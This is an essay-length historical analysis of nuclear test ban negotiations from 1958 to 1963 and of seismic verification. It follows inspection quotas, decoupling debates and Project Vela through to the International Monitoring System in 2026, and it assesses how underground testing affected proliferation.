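The experts did not settle who would send the inspectors. Western delegates wanted an inspection after every suspicious unidentified event. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto. Teller complained that the conference had not discussed evasion, and compared the situation to a contest between bootleggers and police in which the bootleggers had a great advantage.

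The next day Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. All three powers ran extensive test series in the two months beforehand. The American series, HARDTACK II, included the underground explosions in Nevada that soon undercut the experts' report.

### The reassessment of January 1959

The negotiators argued about the agenda for the first three weeks, then went ahead without one. The Soviet delegation proposed a treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' network. The Western delegations rejected it because it had no control organisation, no penalties for violators and no link to wider disarmament. By the December recess, the Soviet side had conceded a control commission.

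When talks resumed on 5 January 1959, the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, met Tsarapkin informally and told him that the October explosions had changed the American assessment. The explosions had led American seismologists to lower their estimate of RAINIER's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. A weaker signal meant that more earthquakes would match an explosion of a given yield, and Wadsworth said there might be ten to fifteen times as many as the experts had estimated. The direction of first motion was also harder to read. The network would therefore reach 90% identification at about 20 kilotons instead of 5, and restoring the 5-kiloton figure would take far more stations.

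The National Academies describe a smaller setback, in which the lowest yield that could be identified only doubled. Richards and Zavales report what Wadsworth told Tsarapkin, so their figures better reflect what the Soviet delegation heard.

Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist, then gave Congress an estimate of how many events a treaty organisation would have to deal with. The experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that could not be distinguished from a 5-kiloton explosion. Romney expected 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Under the Western rule that every suspicious event should lead to an inspection, those two countries would have received between two inspections a week and more than one a day.

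Romney had to estimate how many earthquakes of each size happen in a year, how small an event the network could reliably record, and how large a signal a 5-kiloton bomb makes. He estimated that there were about 20,000 earthquakes a year at magnitude 4 or above, and thought the network would be reliable only down to a magnitude between 4 and 4.5. Seismologists later revised all three estimates, but his were the ones Congress had in 1959.

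Within weeks Albert Latter, Richard's brother, presented his theory of decoupling, the muffling of a test in a large cavity. The HARDTACK data had implied a need for more stations, but the theory implied that a determined cheat could defeat even a dense network. In March the Berkner Panel was less alarmed about cavities and proposed remedies. It thought that unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. It also asked for about $18 million a year for seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government spent the money on Project VELA, which produced most of the new evidence in the later negotiations.

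Soviet delegates refused to consider the HARDTACK data, saying the seismometers were not the type the experts had specified. The Americans answered that theirs had performed better in a trial. The cavity theory angered the Soviet delegates, who asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to get round it.

On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only the tests that everyone agreed they could police, those under water and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev refused, saying that the United States would keep testing underground and in space. Eisenhower had therefore proposed the main idea of the 1963 treaty four years earlier.

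Late that year a technical working group met to examine the disputed seismic data. Bethe, who favoured a ban, and Albert Latter presented the cavity theory. Bethe later said the Russians "seemed stunned" by the idea, which implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. British delegates had results from small TNT explosions in cavities, which seemed to support the theory.

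The group also failed to agree on which events inspectors could visit. Soviet scientists wanted to limit visits to events that showed positive signs of being explosions. The Western scientists said no such signs were known, so they could only rule out events that were clearly earthquakes and treat the rest as suspect. The Soviet side estimated that this would open most recorded events to inspection. The group reached no joint conclusion, and each delegation attached its own annex to the report.

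### A threshold at magnitude 4.75

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, but only those underground tests that the network could monitor. These were tests with a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons in Nevada rock. Joint research would then lower the threshold. Inspectors could visit the sites of 30% of unidentified events, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union. According to the National Academies, the American drafters defined the threshold by magnitude rather than yield to avoid arguing about how different rocks and cavities change the signal.

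There was already a hint of how much the rock could affect the strength of seismic waves. On 3 March Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported waves as strong as those from 5 kilotons under RAINIER conditions. Albert Latter said he did not accept the claim, because the Russians had given no details to confirm it.

On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the research programme, provided that all three powers also stopped testing below magnitude 4.75 in the meantime. It did not accept the quota, because it wanted the number of inspections to be a political decision. *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, an American background paper from that spring, calls a political quota unacceptable. After meeting the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, Eisenhower agreed to a moratorium on small tests that would begin once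 the parties had signed a threshold treaty with an agreed quota. The Soviet Union accepted this sequence.

This left the length of the moratorium, the quota and several disputes about running the network unresolved. The United States wanted 47 control posts in the first phase, 21 of them in the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation proposed 68, with 15 of them in the Soviet Union and more in the southern hemisphere, where the Western powers often tested. It also wanted no inspections during the first phase, which would probably last four years. The leaders planned to settle the quota and the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May. But Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk at the start of that month, and the summit collapsed. The scientists planning the joint research went home at the end of May without filing a report.

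### The end of the moratorium

The nuclear testing moratorium formally lapsed at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all held off testing for another twenty months, though France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

In April 1961 the new Kennedy administration revived the threshold treaty with a sliding quota of 12 to 20 inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered only three. The Americans also wanted a single neutral administrator, while the Soviets wanted a council of three, one from each bloc and one neutral, that could act only unanimously. In Washington the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department were pressing to resume testing, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its published diplomatic papers.

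On 28 August the American negotiator Arthur Dean offered to drop the threshold in return for more control posts or inspections. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It carried out 30 atmospheric explosions in 60 days, including one of nearly 60 megatons, the largest ever. American laboratories were unprepared. Officials had not even let them buy cable during the moratorium, in case that looked like a plan to resume testing. The United States held its first new test, a small underground one, on 15 September.

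A panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary work for the series during the moratorium. This hardened the American position, and for years the United States refused any halt to underground tests without a formal agreement. But seismic stations could not have detected the preparations, which made no seismic signal. John McCone, the director of the CIA, raised this problem again in 1963, noting that the draft treaty provided no way to inspect laboratories for secret preparations.

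In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its acceptance of on-site inspections altogether. The three-power conference ended in January 1962, and the talks moved to a new committee of eighteen nations in Geneva, eight of them non-aligned.

### Fewer earthquakes and smaller quotas

Project VELA began to reduce the estimates of Soviet earthquakes in 1962. American scientists had based them on records from 1932 and 1936. With newer data, they cut their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170. Dean told reporters at Geneva airport on 14 July that the United States might not need stations inside the Soviet Union after all. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that his superiors in Washington told him the same day that they had not decided to give up control posts or reduce inspections.

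On 27 August the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties. The first banned tests of any size and required inspections. It didn't specify how many, but the delegates said the number would be below the earlier 12 to 20. The second banned tests everywhere except underground and needed no inspectors. A Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze estimated that the detection system in the first draft would miss explosions below 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff and below 10 to 20 kilotons in loose alluvium. Nitze said that explosions this small were enough for the Soviet Union to study most of the important principles of weapons design. The Soviet delegation rejected the first draft because of the inspections and the second because it allowed underground tests.

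The Cuban missile crisis in October made both leaders more willing to compromise. Soviet negotiators took up the idea of sealed automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, which had come from a meeting of American and Soviet scientists. These stations would need no foreign staff on Soviet soil. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would also accept two or three inspections a year, the number he believed the Americans had offered.

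His belief came from two conversations in New York between Dean and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, with no interpreter present. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denies ever suggesting such a number. He says that on 7 November he asked for closer to eight to ten inspections, and about as many staffed stations. He thought a quota of three was useless because the Americans would always have to keep an inspection in reserve, and once they had used one there would be endless argument over using the others. In practice, he argued, they would have only one.

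The American accounts differ on what Kuznetsov read out on 7 November. According to Dean, it was a note from Khrushchev that offered at most two or three inspections. William Foster, the head of ACDA, said in a statement in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1* that the text still ruled out any inspection. Both accounts give Dean's figure as eight to ten inspections, which Kennedy repeated to Khrushchev on 28 December.

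In January 1963 American and Soviet negotiators held ten private meetings in New York and Washington, with British diplomats joining partway through. The Soviet side handed over a list of its 73 permanent seismic stations, and each side gave figures for background noise at possible black box sites, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that the Soviet side chose sites in the United States near Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, three centres of the American weapons programme. On 16 January Foster complained that the United States had halved its demand for inspections while the Soviet Union had never offered more than three, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. On 31 January the Soviet side ended the meetings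 and returned the matter to Geneva.

### Seven against three

Accounts differ on how far apart the two sides were at the end. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 Khrushchev was proposing three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Richards and Zavales instead give three and seven as the numbers of automatic stations each side proposed, and write that Washington was asking for eight to ten inspections and Moscow was offering two or three.

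By March 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and seven automatic stations in the Soviet Union. The American delegate, Charles Stelle, gave both numbers in a speech on 13 March, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963). According to ACDA, a British and American memorandum of 1 April repeated them. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), in which McCone recorded a talk with Foster on 6 February, gives the earlier American policy as ten of each and adds that Foster personally thought six inspections would do. The National Academies state that the Americans held out for eight to ten stations, but by March they were asking for only seven.

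| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1960 | about 20 inspections, 21 staffed posts | inspections to be a political decision, 15 staffed posts |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20 inspections | 3 inspections |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12 to 20 | none |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 inspections, 8 to 10 stations | 2 or 3 inspections, 3 automatic stations |
| March and April 1963 | 7 inspections, 7 automatic stations | 2 or 3 inspections, 3 automatic stations |

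*Inspections are per year; all figures are for Soviet territory.*

Daley says that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. In Dean's account, though, the American number began as a formula, with one inspection for every five unidentified events. That meant 12 inspections a year if there were 60 events, as Soviet scientists claimed, and up to 20 if there were 100.

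By March 1963 the link between unidentified earthquakes and inspections was much looser. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), summarises what witnesses had just told Congress. Of about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0, distant stations could definitely identify 20. Another 75 would show some signs of being earthquakes, and the remaining 75 would be unidentified. Inspecting one in five of those unidentified events would take 15 inspections. Officials argued that intelligence and geography would make many of them less suspicious, since some were in deep water or remote places. Stelle himself described the offer of seven inspections in bargaining terms, as "a forward move to meet the Soviet position".

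Communist delegates used the revised data to attack the inspections. At the same meeting in Geneva, the Romanian delegate, Macovescu, quoted American senators who had spoken of a "monumental error" in the old earthquake counts. He argued that the demand for inspections had been political all along and that the science was a pretext. Stelle had already replied a week earlier that his government had used the best data available at the time.

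The two sides had not agreed what an inspection was, so they were further apart than the difference in their numbers. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked, "the number of what?" Stelle gave the American answer in his speech. The side requesting an inspection would choose the event, using data from at least four seismic stations to locate it. Its inspectors could then search an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, up to 30 km long. The team would have 20 to 28 members. If the site was in the Soviet Union, 14 of them would be American and British technicians, and the chief would be American or British. The team could fly low over the area, walk it and drill. The host could keep them out of a sensitive defence installation, but the other side could then cancel the visit without using up its quota, and might have grounds to leave the treaty.

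Stelle said that the Soviet Union had not replied to any of this. The National Academies find it hard to judge whether the parties could have settled such procedures even after agreeing on the number of inspections. They note that the United States would have had to simplify its procedures, and the Soviet Union would have had to allow far more access than it had yet shown signs of accepting.

Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise, but neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy felt secure enough at home to propose it. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues on the offer of three. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Senator Thomas Dodd argued in a letter that FAS reprinted that "advances in the science of deception" had outstripped advances in detection, and that each American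 concession had further weakened the inspection system. In March Romney testified that the proposed stations could detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite and 2 to 6 kilotons in tuff, but that testing in a cavity could still greatly weaken the signal. Richards and Zavales think the Senate would probably have rejected a comprehensive treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a quota of inspections.

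### The treaty of August 1963

Kennedy had not given up on inspections that summer. Seaborg (1963), the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes in his *Office Diary* a White House meeting on 21 June at which the president asked whether the British still thought inspections necessary. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without also asking for a halt to underground tests. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to seek a comprehensive ban and to settle for a limited one if he had to.

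When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections, not even the two or three he had offered before. (The National Academies date the withdrawal of that offer to 2 July, and ACDA dates it to some time after the treaty was signed.) Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, tried to meet Soviet seismologists, but his hosts told him they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable.

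The negotiators turned to the limited draft of August 1962 and finished in ten days. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in the banned environments, and in return the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw. The three governments signed on 5 August.

The treaty has five short articles and no provisions for verification, such as control posts, black boxes, inspectors or a commission. Even its one limit on underground tests, the rule about escaping debris, is something other states can check from outside. In a 1965 proposal for a new threshold treaty, ACDA described the 1963 treaty's approach as banning all tests the United States could detect unilaterally.

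To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, the administration accepted four safeguards, the first being an extensive programme of underground testing. In August, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of larger underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 to 19.

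## When did monitoring become good enough for a full ban?

The last of the four safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded in 1963 was better US monitoring. Seismologists were already working on it, and they later overturned the numbers that Carl Romney had given Congress in 1959. Richards and Zavales show this by comparing his testimony with later findings.

| | Romney's estimate, 1959 | Later value | When |
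|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide, magnitude 4 and above | about 20,000 | about 7,500 | 1985 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense global network can reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 | 1994 |
| Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a 5-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | about zero | early 1970s |

The number of ambiguous earthquakes fell so far because two errors had multiplied each other. Romney's earthquake count was 2.7 times too high, and his yield formula, which did not fit Soviet rock, inflated the total by a further factor of about 3.5. Correcting both errors would reduce the total roughly ninefold, from 100 to 500 ambiguous events to between 11 and 54, and better identification removed the rest.

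Romney's figures implied that his network would also have struggled even to record a 5-kiloton bomb. By the later figures, the same bomb makes waves about 30 times larger than the weakest a good network can reliably detect. The Geneva experts' 1958 guess was closer to the truth, although they relied on the unreliable first-motion method.

### Paying for better seismology

Before 1960 seismology depended on "a handful of dedicated workers" with minimal resources, according to a history by the National Academies. At the end of the Second World War most observatories had no properly calibrated instruments. Without calibration, a seismologist cannot convert the height of a recorded wave into ground movement, and so cannot compute a magnitude. This was still a problem in October 1958, when fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two useful Nevada explosions could measure magnitude.

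The Berkner Panel wanted modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations. It asked for $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years to set off underground explosions for research. The Defense Department started a programme in response on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran it as Project Vela, and the part on underground tests was called Vela Uniform.

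Spending rose fast. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) puts spending on the programme at $10 million for the first fiscal year and a rate of about $66 million a year for the next, which made it the largest earthbound science project in the United States. These figures cover the whole programme, including test explosions and research on inspection. For seismology alone, the National Research Council gives a total of $202 million before 1970, or about $20 million a year, compared with the old rate of $0.7 million a year.

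Much of the money went into instruments. The World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network began with 123 stations, most of them outside the United States. Each record began and ended with a calibration pulse, so analysts could compare the size of a wave at any two stations. According to the National Academies, earlier networks had rarely achieved this. The comparison of surface waves with body waves depends on this kind of measurement. The network's earthquake records also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

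The United States also built seven small domestic arrays to the Geneva experts' specification. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect magnitude 4 events from more than 3,200 km away, but in 1962 its operators did not expect to identify events reliably unless they approached the size of a 5-kiloton explosion. Deep boreholes helped more because they raised the signal-to-noise ratio five- to tenfold. That lowers the detectable magnitude by 0.7 to 1 unit, about the difference between Romney's threshold and the later one.

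ARPA later paid for much larger arrays, including the Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana and NORSAR in Norway. These recorded digitally, so computers could filter the signals and add them together. Digital recording could also capture both strong and weak signals on the same instrument, which paper records could not.

Bates described the goal as a marked improvement within two years. Vela reduced the earthquake counts in that time, but the paper that established the best method of identification came out a year late, in June 1963. ARPA's seismic research budget later fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and inflation made the real drop steeper.

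### Did seismologists reach the 1963 standard by the late 1960s?

Richards and Zavales say they did, but describe the standard as a ban on explosions of magnitude 4.75 and above in one passage and as monitoring down to magnitude 4 in their conclusion.

The evidence for the easier standard is good. With records as good as the standard network's, analysts could identify every event of magnitude 4.5 or more, using the surface-wave comparison to resolve the cases that depth and position left open. Richards and Zavales add that the network would have needed more stations to improve detection in Eurasia, where the Soviet Union was. The study behind this finding also dates from 1983, so it is a judgement in hindsight.

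Magnitude 4 is a more relevant standard for 1963 than 4.75, because the United States had dropped the 4.75 threshold in the spring of 1962 and the full ban it proposed that August had no lower limit. The evidence for magnitude 4 came in 1971 and covered only Nevada, and the results were not released for several years. The early 1970s is therefore a safer date than the late 1960s for when monitoring became good enough for such a ban.

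Monitoring looks better when measured in kilotons. A magnitude of 4.5 corresponds to about 5 kilotons in Nevada tuff, the experts' target in 1958, and to only about 1.2 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. But the Semipalatinsk formula was not published until 1992, so American officials in the late 1960s could not have proved how good their monitoring system was.

None of this covers a test in a cavity. A network that worked down to magnitude 4.5 would have missed even a 10-kiloton explosion in salt if it was fully decoupled. The best reason not to worry about such tests was that they were hard to arrange. In September 1962, Vela engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging. A secret tester would have had to do the same work without anyone noticing.

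### Would the Geneva network have done better?

The second claim concerns the network of about 170 control posts that the experts recommended in 1958 and no one built. Richards and Zavales think it would have monitored the world down to magnitude 3, a tenfold improvement on magnitude 4 in the size of the waves detected. By the Semipalatinsk formula, the improvement in yield would be a factor of about 20, if the formula holds for explosions that small.

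Richards and Zavales base this on the performance of later networks. The International Monitoring System (IMS) is also designed to have 170 seismic stations, but only the 50 primary stations determine how small an event it can detect. Those 50 can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. Richards and Zavales consider this significantly better than what planners in 1960 expected from all 170 posts.

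The comparison slightly overstates how well the older design would have worked. IMS stations send digital data to a central office where computers sort it, whereas the posts of 1960 would have produced paper or film. By the earthquake formula given earlier, there are about 59,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 and above, or 160 a day. Each would have appeared on the records of many stations, and analysts would have had to match those records by hand. The seismometers might well have recorded a small test without anyone noticing it.

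The first phase of construction alone would probably have taken four years, so a network agreed in 1960 would not have been working properly before about 1964. In May 1960, a Pentagon-sponsored study put the cost of the 21 Soviet posts at $1 billion to $5 billion, which horrified Secretary of State Christian Herter. But the planners had included large American-built airfields in the Soviet Union and icebreakers to bring in supplies, and officials declared the study invalid within weeks.

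Even so, the claim is probably right about detection. Unlike distant stations, posts inside the Soviet Union would have recorded strong waves from nearby, and their operators could have improved the equipment over time. The claim is less certain about identification, because no number of posts would have helped much until seismologists knew what to look for in the records.

### Learning from the tests a ban would have stopped

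Much of what seismologists learned after 1963 came from recording underground nuclear tests, which a full ban would have prevented. Vela Uniform included seven such explosions between October 1963 and July 1971. The first, the 12-kiloton SHOAL in Nevada, took place less than twelve weeks after the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed. The 80-kiloton LONG SHOT in the Aleutians provided the surface-wave result that Liebermann and colleagues published in 1966, and SALMON and STERLING provided the first measurement of nuclear decoupling.

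The dependence may go back further. James Brune's June 1963 comparison used 35 explosions in the California–Nevada region, of which RAINIER and the underground shots of October 1958 account for at most nine. Unless many of the others were chemical blasts, most must have come after the United States resumed testing in September 1961. In that case, a lasting moratorium would have left seismologists with much less evidence for the method that could have supported a permanent ban.

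They could still have learned a lot without any nuclear tests. Earthquake recordings are enough to establish how many earthquakes occur, how deep they are and how noisy each station is. The 1962 recount of Soviet earthquakes needed only this data, as does the rule that dismisses most larger events as earthquakes based on their depth or location.

Chemical explosions could have filled some of the remaining gaps. The Soviet TNT blast in Kirgizia provided a hint about the local rock more than a year before the first Soviet underground nuclear test. Richards and Zavales would now expect that blast to have a magnitude of about 4.5, the same as a 5-kiloton explosion under RAINIER conditions. The Soviet report that Albert Latter refused to accept was therefore about right. American chemical shots in salt cavities had also cast doubt on Latter's decoupling factor. Specialists in quarry blasting already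 knew something about the different mixture of waves that explosions produce.

Chemical explosions were less useful for testing identification at long range. A blast of several hundred tons is expensive, and even the one in Kirgizia was barely large enough for the surface-wave method as analysts later applied it worldwide. Seismologists would have had to rely on the recordings from 1957 to 1963 and might have taken years longer to trust the method at lower magnitudes.

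A full ban would have made some of the later research unnecessary. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, so seismologists put great effort into estimating the exact yields of Soviet tests. Under a full ban, they would only have needed to establish that an explosion was nuclear.

Negotiators could also have allowed a few nuclear explosions for research. ARPA had planned some for 1960 but postponed them because the two sides could not agree on safeguards. Soviet delegates objected that the explosions might help develop weapons, and the Pentagon was planning to add experiments on weapons effects. In March 1961 the Kennedy administration offered to seek legislation allowing Soviet representatives to look inside the devices. Vela's seven explosions were a tiny fraction of the 1,500 underground tests that followed, so a ban with a narrow exception for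 jointly inspected research would have hindered seismology much less than a ban without one.

### Two decades of joint trials

Until the mid-1970s each superpower mostly improved its own monitoring. In July 1976, after a Swedish proposal, the disarmament committee in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. The group first reviewed research, then designed and tested a system. The group continued its work for twenty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War.

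In its first worldwide trial, in 1984, participants mainly exchanged short lists of measurements, such as the arrival times and sizes of waves. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings themselves, which let scientists in other countries check the measurements. A second trial in 1991 included recordings. The third, which began in 1995, tested the seismic part of the eventual treaty system at full scale. It used an experimental international data centre that had grown out of an ARPA-funded centre for seismic studies.

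Negotiators resumed talks on a full ban in January 1994 and had a treaty text in 1996. They adopted the group's approach for the seismic network and modelled the treaty's other three networks on it. By 1994 scientists from both blocs had spent years running the same trials, whereas the experts of 1958 had worked together for only seven weeks. Governments had helped by giving the group long mandates and letting it choose its own leaders, and research institutes in many countries had contributed staff and equipment.

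### The network in 2026

The IMS has four kinds of sensor. Its primary seismic stations send data continuously to an international data centre in Vienna. Its auxiliary seismic stations send recordings on request, to help analysts characterise an event that the primary stations have detected. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, gives the state of construction at the end of 2025. A certified facility meets the technical specifications.

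| Facilities | What they detect | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | waves through rock | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | the same, on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | radioactivity in samples | 16 | 14 |

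Certification of monitoring facilities has slowed as the easier sites have run out. The conference abstract *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* reports that the first facilities were certified in 2000, that the total reached 300 in 2019, and that the few remaining ones pose the hardest logistical and political problems. By the end of 2025 the total was 307.

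Certification does not guarantee that a station works. The eleven hydroacoustic stations did not provide full coverage until July 2026, after a repair described in the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in a February statement (CTBTO, 2026) that its monitoring system can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is a tenth of the yield the Geneva experts aimed for in 1958. By the 1992 formula, a 500-tonne explosion at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 4.2, and its waves would be roughly nine times larger than the weakest the primary stations can detect in Eurasia. The official figure looks cautious for hard rock, presumably because it also has to cover softer rock and less well-monitored regions.

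Floyd (2026) writes in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future* that, in practice, the network has detected every test North Korea has declared. Stations outside the treaty system also help detect tests. According to *Scientific American*, one American consortium was receiving data from 1,797 stations by the end of 2008, and coverage around Korea was dense enough for analysts to detect underground explosions of a few per cent of a kiloton.

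Floyd has said that his organisation is "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to an April 2026 report by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The disputed signal from near Lop Nur in June 2020 was far below that level. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but no one can request one until the treaty enters into force, and nine of the 44 ratifications it requires are missing. The organisation has only rehearsed inspections, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It scheduled a third large exercise for October and November 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

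The equipment is also getting old. The CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running instruments past their useful life, and in late 2025 its members adopted a budget with no nominal growth for the next two years. *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (Giovannini, 2021) reports that the system has cost almost $1 billion to build and run, against an early estimate of about $80 million. Giovannini adds that the system's design cannot change while the treaty has not entered into force. The negotiators left out satellites because they were too expensive in the 1990s, and the organisation cannot add them even though they are now cheap.

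### How long was the lag?

The earliest defensible date for good enough monitoring is the late 1960s, about five years after the window for a full ban closed in summer 1963. That date applies to ordinary tamped explosions of about magnitude 4.5 and above. With a stricter threshold of magnitude 4, the gap is about eight years.

Deployment took much longer, mainly because nobody was trying to build an international network. Richards and Zavales write that work on an agreed verification system was "effectively postponed for a generation", apart from a brief revival in the late 1970s. Once serious negotiations resumed, a full-scale seismic trial was running within about a year, thanks to the Group of Scientific Experts. The thirty-year wait is therefore a poor measure of how long the engineering took.

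Acceptance came in stages. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the 150-kiloton limit for years without ratifying it, and from 1982 to 1990 they renegotiated how to verify it. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, credit those talks with changing attitudes about Soviet compliance, but also found that participants had misused technical arguments for political ends. The veteran interviewed in the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's account remembers particular resistance from "exceedingly conservative people" in DARPA, ARPA's successor and the agency that had paid for much of the evidence.

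The table gives the lag both from 1958, when negotiators first needed the tool, and from 1963, when they gave up on a full ban.

| Meaning of "ready" | Event | Date | Years after 1958 | Years after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Brune and colleagues publish the surface-wave comparison | June 1963 | 5 | 0 |
| Demonstrated | Analysts can identify events worldwide down to magnitude 4.5 | late 1960s | about 10 | about 5 |
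| Demonstrated | Nevada data extend the method below magnitude 4 | 1971 | 13 | 8 |
| Deployed | Full-scale trial of the international seismic system begins | 1995 | 37 | 32 |
| Deployed | First IMS facilities receive certification | 2000 | 42 | 37 |
| Deployed | IMS reaches 300 of 337 facilities | 2019 | 61 | 56 |
| Accepted | Washington and Moscow agree how to verify the 150-kiloton limit | 1990 | 32 | 27 |
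| Accepted | Negotiators complete a full ban that includes the IMS | 1996 | 38 | 33 |
| Accepted | The full ban enters into force, with on-site inspections | not by October 2026 | 68 so far | 63 so far |

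## What did the missing ban on underground tests do to the spread of nuclear weapons?

While underground testing stayed legal, the nuclear powers kept improving their weapons, and China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built their first. The 1963 treaty's failure to ban underground tests caused only the part of this that a full ban would have prevented.

### What the tests were for

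Graham and Hafemeister (2009), in *Nuclear Testing and Proliferation*, count 1,039 American and 718 Soviet tests in all environments since 1945, together 85% of the total. France carried out 198, Britain and China 45 each, India and Pakistan six each, and North Korea two by the time they wrote. Of the 1,500 or so underground tests after 1963, more than a hundred involved several explosions, according to Richards and Zavales.

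The United States tested mainly to develop weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also tested to check safety, study weapons physics, certify modifications and maintain confidence in the stockpile. The tests kept designers in practice and showed other governments that the American deterrent worked.

American officials expected a full ban to limit weapons design. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that a ban would freeze nuclear weapons as they stood, except for modest laboratory refinements and whatever a cheat could learn from tests too small to detect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the American draft treaty partly because it would deny the United States "significant and imminent weapons developments" while the Soviet Union tested in secret. McCone and the Chiefs both had reasons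 to stress a ban's drawbacks, but its supporters later described the effect in much the same way.

One supporter, Richard Garwin, illustrated the effect of testing in evidence that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 weighed about 9,000 pounds each and yielded 15 to 20 kilotons. A thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1957 weighed about 400 pounds and yielded 74 kilotons, which is roughly a hundred times as much energy per pound.

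The date of that test weakens the case for blaming the gap. American designers could make light thermonuclear weapons six years before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so a full ban in 1963 would have come after some of their largest gains. It would still have blocked later improvements, such as the warheads that let one missile threaten several targets. The superpowers were free to test these warheads underground and began deploying them in the 1970s. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued in 2001 that a test ban would make it harder for China to put multiple warheads on a mobile missile.

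A full test ban would not have limited the number of weapons, since factories could have kept copying designs that had already passed their tests. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk magazine that the superpowers were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson after China's first test, recommended a full test ban along with separate agreements to stop making nuclear material for weapons and to cut missiles and bombers.

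Experts disagree about how much a country could have gained by cheating on a test ban. The Congressional Research Service reports a National Academies finding that no country could hide tests above 20 kilotons, the size needed to develop full thermonuclear weapons. John Foster, a former weapons laboratory director, replied that an experienced country could test at a few hundred tons or less and scale up the results with confidence. If he is right, a ban would have slowed the superpowers less than McCone expected.

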